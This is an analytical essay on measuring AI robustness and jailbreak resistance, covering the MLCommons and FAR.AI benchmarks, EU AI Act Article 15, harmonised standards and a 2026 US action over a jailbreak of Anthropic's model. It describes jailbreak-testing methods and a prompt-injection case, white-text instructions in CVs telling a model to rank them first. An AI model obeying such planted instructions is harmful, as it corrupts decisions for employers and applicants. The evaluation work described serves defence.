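Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real images may not resemble this task. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections and found them larger than the changes attackers are normally allowed to make. No permitted change could turn an image of one class into an image of another, so a classifier that was both accurate and robust had to exist for those images. They attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

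The two results are compatible because they concern different data and different sets of permitted changes. If an attacker may make changes large enough to turn a 2 into a 3, no training method can avoid the conflict. If the changes are small and the classes are well separated, there may be no conflict in principle. But a manufacturer can sell only a classifier it can build, and proving that a good one exists doesn't provide a way to train it.

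This matters when a company tells a regulator that more robustness would make its product worse. The company may be right about today's methods, in which case requiring more robustness could leave a hospital with a scanner that resists tampering but misses more tumours. A regulator could reasonably accept the company's argument for now and review the question in two years. A permanent exemption would need evidence that the conflict lies in the task itself, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't always.

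### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, proposed a simple measure of jailbreak resistance in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines the "resilience gap" as the share of safe responses to ordinary prompts minus the share after an attacker has altered them. The ordinary prompts already ask for harmful material or touch on risky subjects, so the baseline measures how safely a model responds to users who don't attempt a jailbreak.

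MLCommons gave 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm to 39 text models, then used known jailbreak techniques to make attack versions of the same prompts. The average share of safe responses fell from 79.89% on the original prompts to 60.07% on the attack versions, and 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and MLCommons withheld their names, so the results are weak evidence of how the best-defended commercial systems would perform.

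A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.41 points, but it also had the lowest share of safe responses both before and during the attacks. Because that share was already low before the attacks, it had less room to fall. The benchmark also gives every attack technique equal weight, and Goel and colleagues found that a few techniques caused much of the drop in safe responses while the least effective had almost no effect. Whoever chooses the techniques could therefore shrink the average gap by adding ineffective ones.

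The scoring is another weakness. A language model judged the answers, and in a check against 921 examples it marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. On ordinary prompts, it marked only about 20% of answers as unsafe. An error rate of 29.7% on safe answers would have produced a higher figure even if every answer had been harmless, so the judge must wrongly mark safe answers as unsafe less often on ordinary prompts than on attack prompts. Some of the gap between the ordinary and attack results therefore probably comes from judging errors. Correcting the attack results with the published error rates would put the true share of unsafe responses near 19%, about half of the 40% that the judge marked as unsafe. This is a rough calculation, since the 921 examples may not represent the full test, but the correction is as large as the gap.

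MLCommons acknowledges that these error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Goel and colleagues also say that their grades don't assess risk, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, but they suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each category before releasing a model. This is sensible as an internal alarm, since a company whose gap doubles after an update should find out why.

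### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a different kind of measure, the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, many from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on the four models.

The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five threat areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination began with eight requests per area. Those that worked on at least half went on to another 24, and those that passed that round were run on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

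| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The difference between the models is the most secure finding. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on each model, and the order of the models never changed when they varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates. The dollar figures are much less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards cost $24, which is the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For the same model, attacks and area of harm, the technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. The estimate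 is $206 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply and then confirms that the best ones are reliable, and $954 if the attacker runs a full test on every candidate.

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. It estimates, with 95% confidence, the least that an attacker should expect to spend if a universal jailbreak exists and the attacker searches as FAR.AI did, but a lucky attacker could find one on the first day. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more expensive, so the figure doesn't set a minimum cost for those attacks.

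There are more than 100 million possible combinations, and the failure of 1,000 randomly chosen ones can only rule out a success rate above about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million, up to 300,000 combinations could still work. Many of those would be near copies of each other, and the number is unlikely to be that high because 500 expert attempts also failed. But FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that the two models "did not fail once", which a reader could easily take to mean more than the test established.

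Judging errors also affect the counts. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 responses and found that the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the judges missed a third, so even a technique that always worked would appear to work on only about two-thirds of requests. The misses can't be quite that even, because expert guidance helped find ten universal biological jailbreaks in an earlier Grok model. Still, finding none in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. False positives were rare, at 2.3%, so the successes FAR.AI counted are more trustworthy than the failures.

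The test doesn't measure whether the harmful answers were correct, or how much they would help someone who acted on them. It also excludes narrow jailbreaks by design. In July, it found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, a month after the US government had acted over a flaw that Anthropic called narrow. That result is compatible with the flaw being real, and the test could not have settled the dispute over it.

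FAR.AI published a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable attack built from the listed techniques can reliably obtain practical help with the weapons and cyberattacks in the test. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers already defend against with publicly described methods, and it says a model that fails lacks protection that its competitors have. It also says that a model may meet the standard and still be insecure.

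### Which measure could support a legal threshold?

Two competent laboratories applying the same legal threshold have to reach the same result, and the threshold has to keep its meaning for as long as the rule is in force. Robustness is a matter of degree, as Jensen and colleagues emphasise, so lawmakers will have to choose a threshold that the science doesn't supply. Article 15(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for this purpose.

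Existing benchmarks disagree too much for a law to require a good result without specifying the test. The security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a security score of 65.35 when the model first appeared there, which put it well down the ranking. FAR.AI, however, found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. The two organisations use different tests, so they could both be right. But if the law required only a good result on "a recognised benchmark", OpenAI could submit whichever result was more favourable.

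Benchmarks also go out of date. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking based on 1,000 human-written prompts, has been labelled "deprecated" since January 2025, so a statute that named it would now depend on an abandoned test. Developers can also train their models to refuse the exact prompts in a public test. MLCommons and FAR.AI withhold details of their attacks from the public, partly to prevent misuse, but share them privately with the developers concerned. A regulator would need a similar arrangement, because a company that loses its market after failing a test will want to see the details.

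A mathematical certificate is the strongest evidence available. A regulator could reasonably require one for a sensor whose disturbances it can quantify, but a certificate is no use for a chatbot. The resilience gap would be a poor threshold by itself because a model that is already unsafe can pass. A limit on unsafe responses under attack would avoid that problem if the judges improved.

The price of a jailbreak is a more attractive measure, because officials can compare it with what a criminal might be able to spend. But the result depends on the method. Timm and colleagues label a cost above $5,000 "strong", and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards cost $581 to break by one of their methods and about $6,200 by another. A rule that required $5,000 would therefore ban or approve the same product depending on which method was used. The calculation also includes the developer's price for access.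 If a company halved its prices, its model would become half as expensive to break without any change to its safeguards, and a company that wanted a better score could charge more. The price also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak would allow. The industry's Frontier Model Forum hopes to rate that with the draft scale described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

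FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is the most promising basis for a rule, because tests can establish that a model has failed it. If a listed attack succeeds, the model has definitely failed, and the developer can't excuse this by saying that perfect safety is impossible when a competitor has already stopped the same attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments use the standard in public procurement. This would be a cautious way to try it, since a company that failed would lose a contract rather than its whole market.

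The standard has problems of its own. The companies with the best defences would in effect set the requirements for everyone else, and a smaller firm might struggle to copy defences that took those companies more than a year to build. Buyers may also treat a pass as proof of safety, despite any disclaimer. The standard's most serious omission is false alarms. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defence, but its dollar figures don't count the harmless requests that those defences refuse.

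A workable rule would therefore need at least two limits: one on how often the listed attacks may succeed within a stated number of attempts, and one on how many harmless requests the model may refuse. Engineers could measure both rates if they had better judges. Setting the limits means choosing between filter A and filter B, and the toxicologist and the possible victim have different interests in that choice.

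## What does EU law require, and who decides how robust is enough?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, and leaves it to standards committees, companies and national authorities to work out what that means. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose on the Act's list, such as choosing between job applicants, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

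Companies usually want their products to work, so the European Commission had to explain why a law on robustness was necessary. Its answer was that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures" (quoted in Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Act doesn't state a minimum that a bad product would fail, although a rule with that purpose should.

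### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. A program that marks school exams would therefore have to mark well enough both in its first summer and three years later, after the syllabus has changed.

Paragraph 2, on benchmarks, requires the Commission to encourage others to develop ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but places no duty on companies. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks.

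Under paragraph 3, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A school could use these figures to compare two marking programs only if both providers had chosen the same metrics.

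Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include backup systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a program might send police to one district, where they record more offences because they are there to see them. The program then learns from those records to rate the district as dangerous. Nolte and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped learning can also change its surroundings in ways that make it less accurate. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention that case, but they think the general duty in paragraph 1 may cover it.

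Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. It lists several attacks, including poisoning training data, tampering with a trained model, designing inputs to cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information.

Paragraph 5 of Article 15 is much more specific than paragraph 4. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and found that only 27 directly addressed risks specific to AI. The other 60 required companies to set up processes or produce documents. Six of the eight requirements in Article 15 concerned AI risks, but the article named individual cyberattacks and left accuracy and robustness abstract. The exact counts are open to dispute because the four people who classified the requirements were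 all AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI risks.

### What "as resilient as possible" could mean

The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. Nolte and colleagues read the term as covering unintentional causes of failure, with deliberate attacks falling under cybersecurity. On this reading, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks are mostly cybersecurity matters. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had put accidents and attacks together under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission separated them in its first draft of the Act, though an introductory passage, Recital 27, still includes attacks under robustness.

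Another EU law blurs this division. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts accidents as well as attacks among cyberthreats, and a certificate under that law can serve as evidence that an AI system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A power cut that corrupts a hospital's database could therefore concern robustness under the AI Act and cybersecurity under the Cybersecurity Act. The classification matters because paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, such as staff training, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones, and the required level may also differ.

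Nolte and colleagues reject a literal reading of "as resilient as possible", which would oblige a provider to keep spending as long as any improvement is possible, even if the system became less accurate as a result. They read paragraph 4 as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness, and then limit it with other parts of the Act. Article 8 takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 calls for a balance between requirements and allows some risk to remain.

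Because the law refers to the state of the art, the level of robustness it requires can rise without an amendment. Once several competitors have fixed a weakness, a provider will struggle to argue that its own product could not avoid it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard relies on the same reasoning. But the law does not list weaknesses, so an authority would have to establish in each case what competitors can do.

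Nolte and colleagues also infer that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest the reason is that providers have more control over accidents. This is only partly convincing, because a company can test for a broken sensor but has no more control over the lighting in a distant clinic than over a hacker. And if the provider may balance robustness against other aims and accept some remaining risk, "as resilient as possible" may demand little more than "appropriate", though no court has yet had to decide this.

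"Consistent" performance is just as vague. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time every month, and another alternates between 85% and 95%. Both average 90%. Researchers often measure consistency with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for the first system and 25 for the second. The Act doesn't specify whether 25 is too much, or over what period to measure it. It also doesn't define "lifecycle" or the "model flaws" that paragraph 5 lists alongside the attacks.

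Researchers also tend to test models, whereas Article 15 applies to whole systems, including their sensors, databases and user interfaces. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. A tumour detector might work on blurred scans and still be unsafe because the hospital's software attaches its results to the wrong patients.

### General-purpose models

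Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that their failures could affect public health, security or society at large. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

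Article 55 doesn't use the word "robustness", but its cybersecurity duty covers jailbreaks, because Recital 115 includes the circumvention of safety measures among the threats that cybersecurity must address. Nolte and colleagues find no explicit duty to withstand accidental problems, such as noisy data or distribution shift. A model that resists every jailbreak but becomes unreliable when users make spelling mistakes would therefore satisfy the cybersecurity duty. They suggest that the omission may reflect the politics of the negotiations, since the first draft of the Act didn't cover general-purpose models.

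The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission endorsed in 2025, also covers robustness. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure. The Code's examples include jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a model further to remove its refusals. Signatories have to consider how they release a model, since they can't repair the safeguards on a copy that someone has downloaded. They also set out in advance which risks they will accept, and promise not to release a model whose risks go beyond those.

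The Code therefore specifies what companies' safeguards must resist, but not for how long or at what rate of success. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise both the Act and the Code for not specifying clearly enough how robustness is defined and assessed. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore decides whether a general-purpose model's safeguards are adequate. For most high-risk systems, national authorities decide this at the end of a longer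 process.

### From an adjective to a test

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general duties into technical requirements. The European Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards. They accepted its request for AI standards in May 2023. The Commission listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects in the request, alongside others such as risk management and human oversight.

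JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards and sends each draft to the national standards bodies for an "enquiry", in which they collect comments and vote. Normally the committee then revises the draft and puts it to a second, formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote for AI standards that do well in the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an "exceptional and temporary measure". Comments on those drafts wait until the next version of the standard, so if a hospital engineer notices during the enquiry that a test is too easy, companies may use the easy test in the meantime.

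According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard reflects the Act and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity only after it is listed. An authority must then presume that they meet the requirements the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show in another way that they comply.

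The provider usually makes the first judgment. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, it assesses its own system, prepares the technical documents and declares that the system complies. An outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need such a check. National market surveillance authorities can investigate after a system goes on sale and impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

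The standards are late; they were originally due by 30 April 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows that one of the main ones, on how companies should organise their compliance work (quality management), had been published by July 2026. The cybersecurity standard was still in draft. It was due to go to enquiry by August 2025 but did not go until 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date.

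The draft cybersecurity standard covers both organisational and technical solutions, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), so it may fill the gap that Nolte and colleagues noticed in paragraph 5. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given security goal, but someone still has to choose that goal.

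The robustness standard is further behind. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the committee was still drafting the second part of a "trustworthiness framework", on accuracy and robustness, in January 2026. Luxembourg's data sheet of July 2026 lists the second part's subject as transparency and includes no robustness standard among the major European ones in development. The sheet lists only some standards, and the committee may have moved the robustness work to another document. Companies still have no harmonised standard for the robustness duty in paragraph 4.

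### Can a standard say how much is enough?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard would be enough. Like Freiesleben and Grote, they want every robustness claim to specify what should stay stable and under which changes, and they argue that both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They compare two studies of the same broad family of neural networks, both used to detect disease in images. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it would work on a different population. If a standard required only tests against deliberate attacks, the tuberculosis detector could meet it and still work poorly for patients in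 another country.

They propose layers of standards. A general standard would set common terms and principles, and others would cover particular fields such as healthcare. For each field, experts would list the changes a system is likely to face and link them to suitable tests. An online collection of good practices, which companies could add to, would keep the guidance current between official revisions.

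This would help a provider who doesn't know where to start, but it would require many more standards from bodies that are already late with the general ones. The online collection would have no legal force, so a company that followed its newest advice would gain no presumption of conformity. If companies supply most of the entries, they will also largely define what counts as good practice.

Better technical advice wouldn't settle how many failures to accept, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show for accuracy. Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If two in every 1,000 people have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cases. The Commission's request to the standards bodies avoids this problem by defining accuracy as the ability to do the task a system was designed for, but someone must still decide which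 errors matter most for that task.

Suppose 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. App A misses one of them and wrongly alarms 200 healthy people, while app B misses five and wrongly alarms 50. Let U be the number of false alarms that one missed cancer is worth. The total harm is then

App A: 1 × U + 200

App B: 5 × U + 50

App A is better if U is above 37.5, and app B is better if it is below. No experiment can measure U, because it expresses how much anxiety and how many wasted appointments one should accept to prevent a missed cancer. Some philosophers deny that any such exchange rate exists. A developer who reports ordinary accuracy has set U at 1, perhaps without noticing.

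Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find similar judgments in three later steps. A developer may combine several metrics into one score, which hides how much weight each received. The developer also chooses the test data, which can contain the right shares of women and of Black patients but hardly any Black women. Finally, someone sets the pass mark. An app that replaces a dermatologist's examination should perform better than the dermatologist, but a lower standard may be enough for one that only helps a family doctor decide whom to refer.

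They expect the harmonised standards to prescribe procedures and leave most of these decisions to providers, because standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this procedural approach by mapping the Act to practical checks. For robustness, these include stress tests, monitoring for changes in data, red-teaming and a way to hand control to a person. An assessor would confirm that a company had done these things, but the checks have no pass marks. A company could complete them all with poor results and would have to decide for itself whether those results were good enough.

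### Who writes the standards

Experts join JTC 21 mainly through national standards bodies. Taking part requires time and technical knowledge, which large companies can supply more easily than charities or patients' groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Headcounts are limited evidence of influence, since some members do far more of the drafting than others and the national bodies cast the votes. But with that majority, a draft that most companies considered too expensive would be unlikely to advance.

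Critics also object to the secrecy of the process. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. Copyright normally restricts access to the finished standards as well, although someone whose job application was rejected by a program has a strong interest in reading the test that the program passed. In a 2024 case about toy safety and chemicals, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and ordered public access to several of them.

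People usually reply that only practitioners can write tests that work, and this is largely true. A lawyer can require a speech program to tolerate background noise, but knowing which noises cause trouble and how to reproduce them in a laboratory takes experience building such programs. A committee without that knowledge could write a test that no product can pass or that every product passes.

But this argument supports letting practitioners decide how a test is done more than it supports letting them set the pass mark. An engineer can explain how to count missed melanomas but has no special authority on how many a patient should accept. Some practitioners also work for universities and public laboratories rather than companies with products to sell, and governments could pay more of them to attend. If the final standards contain no pass marks, each provider will set its own, so companies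 will have gained something without having to argue for lenient ones.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses on the Act's list, and a year later for AI in regulated products. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would not have the full set of standards in time. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and gave the missing standards as a main reason for delaying the duties. It initially planned to start them only after standards or other guidance became available, with a final deadline by which they would apply regardless.

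The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

A small company has good reason to prefer waiting for a standard. Without one, it would have to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what "appropriate" means, and might have to repeat the work when the official tests arrived. A large competitor could absorb that cost. Authorities in different countries might also reach different conclusions about the same product.

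The objection is that the duties were never supposed to depend on standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that, under the EU's general approach to product law, legal requirements should be precise enough for companies and authorities to apply without standards. If nobody could apply Article 15 by itself, the problem is partly how the article is written. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. Writing them would have taken time too, but a public institution would have decided how robust is enough.

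The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their designs later change significantly. A recruitment program that went on sale in 2027, during the extra months, might therefore never have to meet Article 15. Companies with staff on the committee gained from the delay, while the people left with less protection had few seats. Nothing suggests that the companies slowed the work deliberately, and the subject is difficult enough to explain the delay.

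### A recruitment program

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the program is high-risk, and the company may do the assessment itself. The company built the program on another firm's general-purpose language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case with a bank.

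The company tests the program on 1,000 CVs, 100 of them from suitable applicants. It then repeats the test with the same CVs in an unfamiliar two-column layout. The results, which are invented, could look like this:

| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended (of 900) | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | 89% | 90.5% |
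| Precision: share of recommended applicants who are suitable | 47% | 53% |
| Recall: share of suitable applicants recommended | 80% | 50% |

The program is robust if measured by accuracy or precision, which both improve slightly, but its recall has fallen, and it now misses half of the suitable applicants. An employer with too many applications might not mind, because a larger share of its interviews would go to suitable people, but the 30 suitable applicants who lost their chance because of a layout would. The Act requires the company to justify its choice of metrics but doesn't specify which to use. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a company picks whichever metric makes its system look most stable.

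The law doesn't set the pass mark either. Say the company decides that the program should find at least as many suitable applicants as a human recruiter, who finds 70 in 100. The program fails this test on CVs with the new two-column layout, but if only a tenth of applicants use that layout, it finds 77% of suitable applicants overall and passes. The company has to report accuracy for the groups of people on whom it intends the program to be used, but no one may think of people with two-column CVs as a group, even if most of them come from the same country.

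Suitability is also hard to verify. A biopsy can establish whether a mole was cancerous, but nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. The company will probably judge suitability by past recruiters' decisions, so a program that repeats their prejudices will score well.

The language model makes compliance harder because its developer may update it at any time. The recruitment company is responsible for the result, while Article 55 imposes no explicit robustness duty on the developer. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance. The company can ask for a fixed version of the model, repeat its tests after each update, and keep a simpler ranking method as a backup.

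It must also prepare for applicants who cheat, for example by hiding an instruction in white text that tells the model to rank their CV first. This looks like an attack under paragraph 5, but that paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties", and an applicant may not count as unauthorised because the employer invited them to upload a file. In that case, the stricter wording of paragraph 4 might apply instead. It is sensible to block hidden text and let lawyers decide which paragraph applies.

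From December 2027, a national authority could ask for the company's documents, which would explain all these choices. If the authority thought recall should have counted for more, it would have to base its argument on the word "appropriate". The company could reply that it had chosen recognised metrics, set its pass mark at the level of a human recruiter and met it.

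## What happened when the US government restricted a model over a jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide within hours. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. It shut the model down on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter filter. The US government did not have to argue that the model's robustness was not "appropriate", as a European authority would have to.

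### A voluntary order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, a week before the release. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Trump had worried that the draft would "get in the way" of American innovation, according to Gold in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

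The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use the measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

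The order also bars using this section to require licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer reading the order on 3 June could reasonably have concluded that it needed no permission to release a model.

The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or safeguards. Like Biden's definition of a dual-use model, its category depends on what a model can do, regardless of how reliably the model refuses to do it. The order therefore contained no test for Fable 5's safeguards, and when Anthropic released the model, officials were only a week into the 60 days they had to write the voluntary framework. The order has a new government clearinghouse coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, but gives it no role in approving models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* nevertheless suggests that Anthropic could have waited for the clearinghouse to sign off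 on the release.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Because the safeguards were the main difference between the two, a jailbreak that removed them completely would have given any Fable 5 user the equivalent of Mythos 5.

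Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that people could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. That makes the warning harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor, although Amazon also builds its own models.

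Officials contacted Anthropic the next day. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic didn't do so. At 5:21 that afternoon, it received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

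Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block the model for Americans too. The earlier request to pull Fable 5 voluntarily supports that view, because doing so would also have cut off American users.

### Two accounts of the same week

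On both sides, most of the people who described the talks to reporters spoke anonymously. The table shows what they told Axios and Fox Business, along with public statements from Anthropic and an official description quoted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Account of Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
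| The release | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order and knew that a jailbreak could happen | The government tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release |
| The first response | Anthropic brushed off the concerns | Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix a problem |
| Contact on 12 June | Anthropic told officials that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
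| The jailbreak | A "highly credible trusted partner" reported it, and it opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | It was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other models can also find |

Both accounts of the release could be partly true. An agency that tested Fable 5 might have raised no objection while people in the White House believed nobody had asked them. Fox Business's sources also say the government had told Anthropic to treat this release as the first test of the new order. If so, Anthropic knew officials were watching, but it had no written procedure to follow.

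Outsiders can't check the claim that the jailbreak opened up everything, because the technical evidence isn't public. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring access to the model. Its account also became less favourable. On 12 June it said the technique had been used to find a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. That is more serious than finding a flaw, though still far from a working attack on a bank.

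Some outside experts read the research and sided with Anthropic. Gold reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, saw "some valid findings" but no unique capabilities that could justify such a reaction. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also disputed the danger. According to CyberScoop, she got her copy of the research from Anthropic. The company therefore helped choose who could comment on the evidence, though that doesn't make her wrong.

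The Amazon researchers ran their test on open-source code with flaws that were already known or deliberately planted, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. A model that spots a known flaw may only be recognising something from its training data. Officials worry about Mythos 5's ability to find flaws that nobody knows about, and a test on known flaws can't show whether the jailbreak released that ability.

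### Why other models matter to the argument

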